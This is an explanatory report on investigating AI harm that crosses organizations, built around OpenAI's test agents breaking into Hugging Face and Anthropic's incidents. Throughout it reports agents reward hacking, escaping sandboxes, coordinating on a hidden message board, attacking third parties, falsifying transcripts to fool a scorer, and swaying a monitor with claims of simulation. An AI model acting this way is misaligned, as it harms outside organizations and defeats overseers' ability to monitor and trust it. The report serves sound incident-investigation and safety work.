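# How to investigate AI-caused harm that crosses organizations

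## What does an investigation across organizations have to find out?

AI-caused harm crosses organizations when an AI system run by one organization harms the systems, data or people of another. In the best-known cases of 2026, the system was an agent, a model that uses software tools (a browser, a command line, an online account) over many steps with little human direction. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

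Anyone who investigates AI-caused harm that crosses organizations has to combine records from several of them. These organizations have different interests, and some may not know that they hold anything relevant.

### The parties and their evidence

The harmed organization is the one whose systems, data or people suffered the damage. The developer trained the model and holds its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and are needed to run it again. The operator was running the model when the harm occurred. OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face case, but an operator can also be a customer who pays for access to someone else's model. Cloud and tool providers supply the machines and services through which an agent works. Outside evaluators test models, and their tests can go wrong. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents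 in which a model reached real companies' systems during security exercises that an outside partner had built.

In an invented case, an insurer uses an agent to collect quotes for car repairs. One night the agent gets into the ordering system of a parts supplier that has never dealt with the insurer, and overwrites the price list. The supplier has the damaged database, a login record and a network address. The address belongs to a cloud provider, whose billing records show which customer was renting that machine at the time. The insurer has the instructions it gave the agent and may also have the transcript, which is the record of one agent's run, including its inputs, outputs, tool use and, where kept, its reasoning. The model's developer has the weights, the training history and perhaps complaints from other customers about similar behaviour. An evaluator that tested the model in the spring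 has results that nobody at the supplier knows about.

The supplier is therefore the first to know of the harm but the worst placed to explain it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes this as an inversion. The evidence that best explains a cause, such as weights and training data, also lasts longest, but it usually stays with the developer, where the party that first feels the effects can't reach it. In the paper's fictional example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The developer has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has logs but no weights, and reaches a medium-confidence finding. A regulator that sees only the outputs reaches a low-confidence finding, then learns that the developer has already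 updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assigned these confidence levels by judgement and have not yet tested their method on a body of real investigations, but the ordering is hard to dispute.

Operators' information is incomplete too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that they may be unable to monitor everything users give a model, that systems of several agents are harder to trace, and that logging user data raises privacy concerns.

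### Four jobs that people call "the investigation"

The first job is to contain the damage. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency's standard procedures for federal bodies, cover identifying an incident, coordinating the response, remediating, recovering and tracking whether the fixes worked. This work requires speed and control over the affected machines. In the invented case, the supplier has to close the account and restore its prices, and the insurer has to stop the agent, but neither has to know why the agent did it.

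Attribution means establishing which system carried out an action and which organization it belongs to. This requires records that match across companies. The supplier's network address leads to the cloud provider, the provider's records lead to the insurer, and the insurer must then find the right transcript among perhaps thousands and identify which model version produced it. That last step is currently weak. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model and configuration behind it, and list it among the capabilities the field still lacks.

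Explaining the cause takes longer and requires looking at earlier events. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method from aviation and other safety-critical fields that treats an accident as the end of a chain of causes. System factors are lasting features of the agent, e.g. its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion and include the task, the tools and the information the agent came across. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, and the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. For the insurer's agent, the chain might start with training that rewarded finishing a task by any means, continue with an instruction that didn't specify which websites were off limits, and end with the agent mistaking the supplier's system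 for part of the job. Each link is a hypothesis, and the framework pairs it with the records that could test it.

Assigning liability means deciding who broke the law or who must pay. The findings have to withstand a hostile challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, so investigators need a chain of custody, a record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. They also need to form a view on whose idea the harmful act was. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, sorts actions into those a user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated itself, and those nobody can classify. An insurer that told its agent to log in to the supplier's system is in a different position from one whose agent did so unprompted.

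These jobs can conflict because they involve the same evidence. Rebuilding a compromised server gets the supplier back to work but erases the traces on it. A joint advisory from cybersecurity agencies in Britain, the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Canada lists repairing systems before responders can protect the data as a common misstep, according to Professional Security's summary. TechTarget reported from the same guidance that such a repair can destroy the contents of memory and may also alert the intruder.

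Containment can make a model unavailable to investigators in much the same way. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage and restricted access to it. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that METR's investigators could not query the model for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI said its own researchers could not query it either.

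Explaining a failure requires candour, but the risk of liability discourages it. An engineer's frank account of why a safeguard failed gives colleagues what they need to repair it, but a claimant's lawyer may obtain the same document. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders. It therefore matters from the first day whether staff are talking to a safety investigation or a liability investigation. The first looks for causes in order to prevent a recurrence, and only the second assigns blame or damages.

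Logs may also be deleted before investigators in a slow inquiry can get them. The agencies advised keeping logs for at least a year, but Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic kept a model's inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer where it had detected a violation of its policies.

### What is new when the actor is a model

When the intruder is a model, investigators may be able to read a written record of its reasoning at each step and run it again under slightly different conditions. Investigators of a human break-in seldom have such a record, and they cannot repeat the break-in with the same intruder.

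The written record is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model produces in text before it answers or acts. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts that included it. In *Loss of Oversight*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute that draws on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) rate the chain of thought the most informative signal now available for monitoring models. They expect it to degrade unless developers act to preserve it, because its readability depends on how today's models happen to work.

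Running a model again requires its weights, and the new run rarely reproduces the original exactly. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the outcome may depend on the model version, the settings, the random seed, the documents and tools available at the time, and any updates the provider has made since. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* adds that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation.

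This variation makes an incident harder to reproduce, but investigators can use it to test what a model's behavior depended on. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into third parties' systems, then stopped once its reasoning identified a target as a real company. Anthropic's researchers cut the transcript at that point and had the model continue from there many times. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the apparent restraint in the original run was probably luck. The model never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one or made other details look fake, and it always did when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the situation was real. Stopping therefore depended on whether the model took the situation to be real. The method is limited because another model had to simulate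 the outside systems' responses, and because the hours of attack already in the transcript may have pushed the model to carry on.

Another difference is that the cause may lie in how the model was trained. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a harmless habit, the growing use of goblins in metaphors, to small incentives in training. The habit had grown over several generations of models, without a sudden change in a test score that would have pointed to the cause. Harmful habits can be no easier to trace. When Anthropic looked for the source of the faulty reasoning in its worst incident, it searched its training data and its production models back to the Claude 4 series. It found no single root cause, and no harmed organization could have attempted that search.

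### Reasoning is evidence of a motive, not proof of one

The worst incident also shows how misleading a chain of thought can be. Claude Mythos 5, which had been told it had no internet access, published a malicious software package on a real public repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. On July 30 Anthropic reported that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It later withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

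Three results showed that the model's stated belief was, at the least, a poor account of what drove its behaviour. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly said so in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. When researchers edited the transcript to make the real internet more obvious, the model acknowledged in 88% of reruns of one decision point that its target might be real, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the route it had chosen. It is less clear whether the model in some sense knew better, and Anthropic describes its evidence from inside the model as weak.

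Other research supports this caution. A model's written reasoning is informative only if it faithfully represents how the model reached its decision, an assumption that *Lie to Me* (2026) calls crucial. In a study by Young, cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), faithfulness scores for 12 models with public weights ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Reasoning can also be incomplete as well as wrong. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model that had to choose two shows from a list of 14 picked the same cartoon every time, and its reasoning left out the cause. Investigators cannot simply look up how faithful a given model's reasoning is because, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

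Anthropic's researchers still trust the model's reasoning, together with its answers to follow-up questions, more than they trust reruns or readings of its internal activity, because they have more experience interpreting the reasoning. But both sources depend on the model's own account, so an explanation that rests on them alone should be provisional until someone has tested it with a method that doesn't depend on that account.

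### What a complete report should answer

A careful inquiry can still cover only part of an incident. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. They left out how the behaviour arose in training, how far the compromise extended, whether the safeguards worked and whether the planned remedies were sound. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covered the safeguards and how to prevent a recurrence. When investigators divide the work this way, their reports should together answer five questions.

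1. What happened? The answer is a sequence of actions that fits the records of the operator and those of the harmed organization, with the gaps marked.
2. Who was affected? The known victim may not be the only one. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January 2026, which came to light in August while staff were assembling transcripts for METR.
3. Why did the safeguards fail? Investigators can run a stored transcript through the monitoring system and see. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation swayed the monitor as well. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.
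4. Why did the model act as it did? This covers the immediate trigger and, as far as anyone can establish it, the origin in training.
5. Does the remedy address the cause? The agencies' list of missteps includes fixing the symptoms of a breach and leaving its root cause in place. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred had the test environments been cut off from the internet as intended, but cutting them off does nothing about a model that attacks when it finds a way out. To check for that, its researchers rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%.

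## How did OpenAI and Hugging Face work out what had happened?

Hugging Face and OpenAI found out on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials (passwords and access keys) during its own investigation. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two because of the attack.

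### What OpenAI noticed before the intrusion

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, isolated environments that often have no direct internet access. Agents in these sandboxes could still fetch software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted internally. In May, agents with unrelated tasks began leaving messages for one another on Artifactory, and by the end of the month they were using it to reach the internet.

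OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes three occasions on which staff noticed signs of trouble. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents breaking the rules by accessing the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and saw that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on July 4, heavy use by the agents caused an Artifactory outage, and the next day responders found signs that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on July 6 and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were on the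 internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

OpenAI's monitoring picked up parts of the problem, but what one team learned didn't reach the next. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Responders had seen it eight days earlier. Rebuilding Artifactory also wiped the board, but OpenAI had kept the old storage, which is presumably how its later timeline can date messages from May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI came close to agreeing. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary it used "should" instead of "could".

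### Hugging Face investigates an unknown attacker

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, and Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. Several layers of its security produced signals in that time, but nobody connected them during the attack, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the later findings by the IT company noze.

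Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed on July 16. By then the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and was confident that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. It had checked its published software and found it clean, had brought in outside forensic specialists, and was still assessing the effect on customers and partners. It could not identify the model, but considered that the attacker might have either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an unrestricted model with public weights. Neither explanation was right, because the agents were running in a developer's own test with some safeguards switched off on purpose.

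Accounts differ on which authorities Hugging Face told. Booth wrote that it went to local police. Reuters reported that it had alerted the FBI, according to Paganini (2026), in *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini (2026), for *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The best evidence is Hugging Face's own disclosure, which said it had reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies" but didn't name them, so both accounts can be true. Hugging Face had certainly told more than one agency by July 16, before it knew the source. The claim that the FBI was one of them comes from Reuters' unnamed sources.

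### How the two investigations met

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs that evening, but they had no evidence yet connecting it to Hugging Face.

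The two companies connected their investigations through files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI calls that company Organization 1. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face again. Besides the two credentials it had already replaced, Hugging Face had found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, also identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident.

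These were ordinary records of the kind that security teams compare after any break-in. To match them, each company had to see what the other had, but neither needed the model's weights or its reasoning. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the server name, or whether anyone there recognized it as OpenAI's before the call. If investigators had the name before July 16, they had evidence pointing directly to the operator while the company described the attacker as unknown.

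Attribution came 11 days after the first action that Hugging Face later recovered, nine days after the agents entered its production systems and seven days after the intrusion ended. For OpenAI, the match came only about a day after the July 19 alert, but nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw agents on the internet. Reuters reported that OpenAI's staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the story without specifying them, but its own report doesn't contradict that timing, since the alert came on July 19.

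The timing was partly luck. The July 19 alert concerned later activity against OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI describes that activity as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, that alert would not have gone off, and the connection might not have been found until someone at Hugging Face followed up the server name.

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were responsible, though according to Booth no law required it to. Hugging Face had detected, stopped and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. OpenAI's announcement included the sentence "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but readers could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face.

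### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face, the harmed organization, published its main account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. It covers about 17,600 actions that occurred between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. According to noze's tally of the daily counts, 44% of the actions occurred on July 11.

Hugging Face reconstructed this sequence by matching records from its own platform with some of the agents' logs. While shutting the agents out, its staff had retrieved these logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had used as their base. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the passage that explains this. The figure of 17,600 therefore counts only what investigators recovered, and the agents may have done more. Much of the material was also scrambled, but Hugging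 Face deciphered most of it with the help of an AI model running on its own machines. Deciphering it mattered for the clean-up as well as for the history, because a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face later identified.

Hugging Face was most certain about what had happened on its own systems. It found that the agents had opened five customer datasets and had read an internal database without changing it. They had obtained permission to change source code, but no unauthorized change had reached the software that Hugging Face distributes. Its controls had also refused 84 attempts to access stored credentials and keys. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that finding no bulk extraction in the logs that investigators reviewed doesn't mean that no data left its systems. His caution was justified, because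 OpenAI later reported that its agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and that a private 731-megabyte benchmark file from a user's account had ended up in OpenAI's test environment.

Hugging Face had to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened before the agents reached the outside sandbox. It believed that the agents came to steal the solutions to the test, but said that this was an inference. The transcripts later showed that it was only partly right. According to OpenAI's summary, most of the agents already had the correct answers by cheating, but they carried on because they reasoned that the automated scorer might reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. METR and Redwood Research, whose researchers read the transcripts separately, also concluded that the agents were mainly after information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the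 attack gained the agents nothing. Hugging Face could not have discovered this from its logs.

Hugging Face corrected its report several times. One correction distinguished the length of the whole recovered campaign, about four and a half days, from the roughly two and a half days spent inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another, on July 30, clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym had played no part in OpenAI's test, and that an unknown third party had set up the outside sandbox and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a related benchmark.

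The same edit weakened a claim about the stolen data. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, preserves the original wording, in which the agents had accessed "challenge solutions stored in five datasets". On August 3, Schneier quoted the corrected version, which describes five datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the benchmarks. Dubach considers dated corrections like this good practice because they record what the company knew and when. But Forlini writes that an earlier change, which clarified that Modal itself had not been hacked, was made "quietly".

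### Modal and the other services

The outside sandbox ran on the infrastructure of Modal Labs, a cloud company. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said on July 28 that a customer had left a service open where anyone on the internet could run code, and that OpenAI's agent had used it. He said that Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way".

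This distinction affects who counts as harmed. The agents took over a container belonging to Modal's customer, so the customer was itself harmed, while Modal was a provider that could confirm whose container it was and whether the damage had spread. OpenAI's July 21 announcement mentioned neither Modal nor the customer. A week later, OpenAI added seven bullet points to the announcement, disclosing among other things that its models had used accounts on four outside services during the incident. The models used one service as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and they only read from the other two.

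In its August report, OpenAI described the accounts its agents had entered on Modal and on a second service, which it called only "Organization 1". It found no evidence that the activity had affected Organization 1 beyond one user's account. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of the services directly, but this would not necessarily inform the users whose accounts the agents had entered. OpenAI's models had also accessed a few other accounts during evaluations unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

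### OpenAI's technical report

OpenAI's report covers more than Hugging Face's. Its timeline runs from April 20, when agents wrote their first file to Artifactory, through the response in July, and it also covers causes and remedies. OpenAI left out its review of how staff handle this kind of incident, which was still under way. A reader therefore learns that the on-call staff let the June 27 run continue but not why, although stopping it may have been the best chance to prevent the attack.

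OpenAI identified four patterns in the models' behavior as causes. The models looked for ways to get credit without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. They rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. They communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, and they took on goals from one another. The message board provides evidence of the second pattern, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI traced some of these habits to training, where attempts to probe the limits of the environment had become more common and had sometimes earned a reward.

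OpenAI also blamed missing safeguards. It normally monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of its internal coding agents, but it did not do so in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the test relied on hindsight, because OpenAI had tuned its monitors for the review to recognize the behaviour seen in this incident. If the deployed monitors have the same tuning, the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle something new. An alert alone would not have been enough either, given what happened on June 27.

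CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, was the best-known outside adviser. OpenAI said on July 29 that it had worked with advisers including CrowdStrike since the early days of the response. Their task was to validate its understanding of what the models had done in its own network and in Hugging Face's, and of the effect on others. The August report adds that CrowdStrike was there to help OpenAI's outside lawyers and that it helped identify improvements. CrowdStrike's involvement gives some assurance that OpenAI did not check its own work alone, but readers can't tell how much, because OpenAI did not say which findings CrowdStrike tested, what records it used, or whether it disagreed with anything.

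The most useful list of what OpenAI left out is in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents, and did not respond when she asked about it. Without the prompt, outsiders can't judge whether the instructions encouraged the agents to go beyond the task or failed to set limits. She also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which contained code and evidence from the company's systems, whereas OpenAI's was nearly all text and left out the agents' messages. OpenAI did quote a number of messages and lines of reasoning in the summary it published the same day, but it chose those excerpts, and they don't let a reader reconstruct a run.

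### Which facts only one side could supply

| Fact | Who held the evidence | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Hugging Face's published software was intact | Hugging Face | July 16 |
| Which models took part, and in what test | OpenAI | July 21 |
| Which customer datasets the agents opened | Hugging Face | July 27 |
| Whether the agents had breached Modal's platform or only a customer's sandbox | Modal | July 28 |
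| What OpenAI's staff had noticed before the attack | OpenAI | August 5 to 26 |
| What the agents wrote in their reasoning | OpenAI | Excerpts only, August 5 to 26 |

Hugging Face published what it held within two weeks of ending the intrusion, but for most of the rest it had to wait for OpenAI. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and on July 25 publicly urged them to release the details. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that he wanted, among other things, the agents' transcripts, which only OpenAI had in full. OpenAI published its excerpts a month later.

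The two companies' timelines don't always agree on events that both recorded. By Hugging Face's account, the agents ran their first recovered command with full control of the Modal customer's sandbox at 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI's table puts the first confirmed access of that kind at 11:34 UTC, more than seven hours later. The gap may come from incomplete logs, mismatched clocks or different ideas of what counts as confirmed. It doesn't change the overall story, but the companies would have had to resolve it to produce a joint timeline.

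The two companies' records also give different starting points for the agents' dealings with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on July 9, when its recovered logs begin. OpenAI's timeline shows agents using two Hugging Face accounts as early as May 26, in a research workload that OpenAI says has no known connection to the July attack. In September, The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reported that independent investigations had found that OpenAI's agents compromised two user accounts and used them to probe the platform weeks before the main intrusion.

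## What could outside investigators see at OpenAI?

Only OpenAI held the agents' full transcripts, but it let three outsiders read about 1,300 of them. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research group that tests what advanced AI models can do and how they behave. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and he joined on a contract with METR. Their 91-page report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's. Platformer (2026) described the access as voluntary and noted that OpenAI did not have to make so much detail public.

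### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

In a July 28 post, METR urged AI companies to log incidents in which agents misbehaved and to investigate the worst ones in depth. According to The Decoder (2026), it wanted investigators to establish what motivated the behaviour and how those motives arose from training and deployment. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, and the investigators started at OpenAI's offices that evening.

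The agreement covered June 26 to July 13. OpenAI chose both dates, the first because an agent had then gained administrator access to Artifactory, and the second because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. The investigators were to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
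3. What were the key actions, in order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate to a significant degree?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones in METR's July post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR had also proposed asking whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training, but the agreement left those questions out. The investigators could therefore look for the agents' motives but not where those motives came from, although METR had called for both the day before.

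The outside investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers who were investigating the incident, asking about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the data together. These interviews were not meant to establish why the on-call staff had let the June 27 run continue, because OpenAI's conduct was outside the seven questions.

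OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and many of the others are paraphrased. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The report marks these removals and says on its first page that OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

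That statement is useful because the investigators could have worded it differently if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe it. But it covers only their conclusions. It would still be true if OpenAI had removed a detail relevant to something else, such as a manager's decision.

### How the findings changed as the data grew

OpenAI and the investigators had planned a single two-day visit. At the start, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts it had selected and a partial copy of the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, along with the full contents of the board, which arrived late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on August 1, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how complete the data was and had hardly had time to examine the largest part of it.

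OpenAI invited the investigators back for August 5 and 6. Before that visit, they had proposed a much broader set of records, but OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the existing ones because collecting the rest would take substantial extra time. The second visit gave the investigators a better idea of how the agents reasoned about ethical limits and what kinds of messages the agents exchanged, but the investigators remained very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. Their analysis suggested that the roughly 285 transcripts they now had contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack, and OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% in its own check.

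For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI ran a simple search, similar to one the investigators had outlined, for agents that had used the main message board in the week of the attack. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. The earlier transcripts had come from a search for signs of the intrusion, including mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems.

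The new transcripts changed the account. The investigators had seen "PHASEONE" throughout the messages and had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, which had sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they examined at random, nine had received work traceable to it. They also found that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the inquiry had ended after the two days first planned, the public would probably not have learned from it that some of the evidence was false.

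Even six days were too few to read everything. The investigators used an AI model to run 12 searches across the full set for particular kinds of behaviour. They had little time to go through the results of three searches, which covered large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks. They submitted a rewritten report on August 19, and OpenAI returned its last redactions and edits on August 24.

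### What the investigators found

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the message board between July 8 and July 13. These 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely had much effect on what they did. The investigators also searched for agents that considered alerting a human, and found between three and six, none of which did so.

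Excerpts can't provide counts like these. In its August 26 summary, OpenAI quoted several agents that refused to take part or objected to a particular tactic, and concluded that some ethical boundaries could remain active. The quotations are genuine, but a reader who had only those couldn't tell how unusual such agents were.

The investigators told Forlini that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce any answer, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer. OpenAI's technical report is less specific about the motive and describes the attack as a by-product of attempts to solve the tests. The difference affects the remedy, because guarding the answers more closely would have done little to stop agents that could already produce them.

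The agents' actions support this explanation, as does what they wrote about their motives. From the evening of July 9 until the attack began, most of the activity on the board went into projects for fooling the scorer or hiding evidence from it. The investigators could not test the explanation by rerunning the main model with different beliefs about the scorer, because OpenAI had sealed the model. OpenAI's agreement adds little independent support, since OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

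Their findings on concealment are less certain. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, although earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that did not match what the agent had done. All the cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot, and the agents' stated purpose was to trick the scorer. Attempts to deceive people were much rarer, and the clearest were aimed at Hugging Face and other organizations under attack. But successful larger-scale tampering would have been harder to see, so the investigators could not rule it out.

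The investigators also summarized the agents' instructions, which were missing from OpenAI's report. The instructions told the agents to use one specified flaw in the target software and warned that any other approach would fail, so OpenAI had not invited them to cheat on the test. The summary doesn't quote the instructions or make clear whether they mentioned other organizations' systems. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The investigators concluded that impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat.

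Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all 11 agents identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped running. The investigators suspected that some outside process had shut the agents down, but they didn't know what it was. Hugging Face ended the intrusion on July 13 by expelling the remaining agents, but activity had already fallen sharply, possibly for a reason unrelated to Hugging Face.

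### What remained OpenAI's word

OpenAI gave its own account of most of what the agreement excluded. The investigators did not check that account or the company's earlier talk at Black Hat.

| Outside the inquiry | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Events before June 26 | Agents were leaving one another messages by May 12 and had reached the internet by May 26 |
| How the behaviour arose in training | Unauthorized communication increased during a training run that contributed to the main model |
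| Whether the safeguards worked | ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test |
| The extent of the compromise | Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers |
| The later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, July 13 to 19 | Agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster |
| The planned remedies | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, and a pause after the most severe alerts unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

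The investigators examined a shorter period than the agreed dates suggest. Nearly all their data came from July 7 or later. They saw one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on July 6. For the rest of that earlier period, they had only OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. That period included the June 27 alert and the July 4 outage, when OpenAI might still have prevented the attack.

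Because training was excluded, the investigators' explanation was also incomplete. They could trace how one agent, stuck on an impossible task, started the main message board on July 8 and how others quickly understood its purpose. Several OpenAI researchers told them that these models had tended to create such boards since at least May. One also said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted requests from strangers. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents behind the July board came from a model it had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. It is therefore plausible that the agents learned the habit during training, but no outsider had permission to test this.

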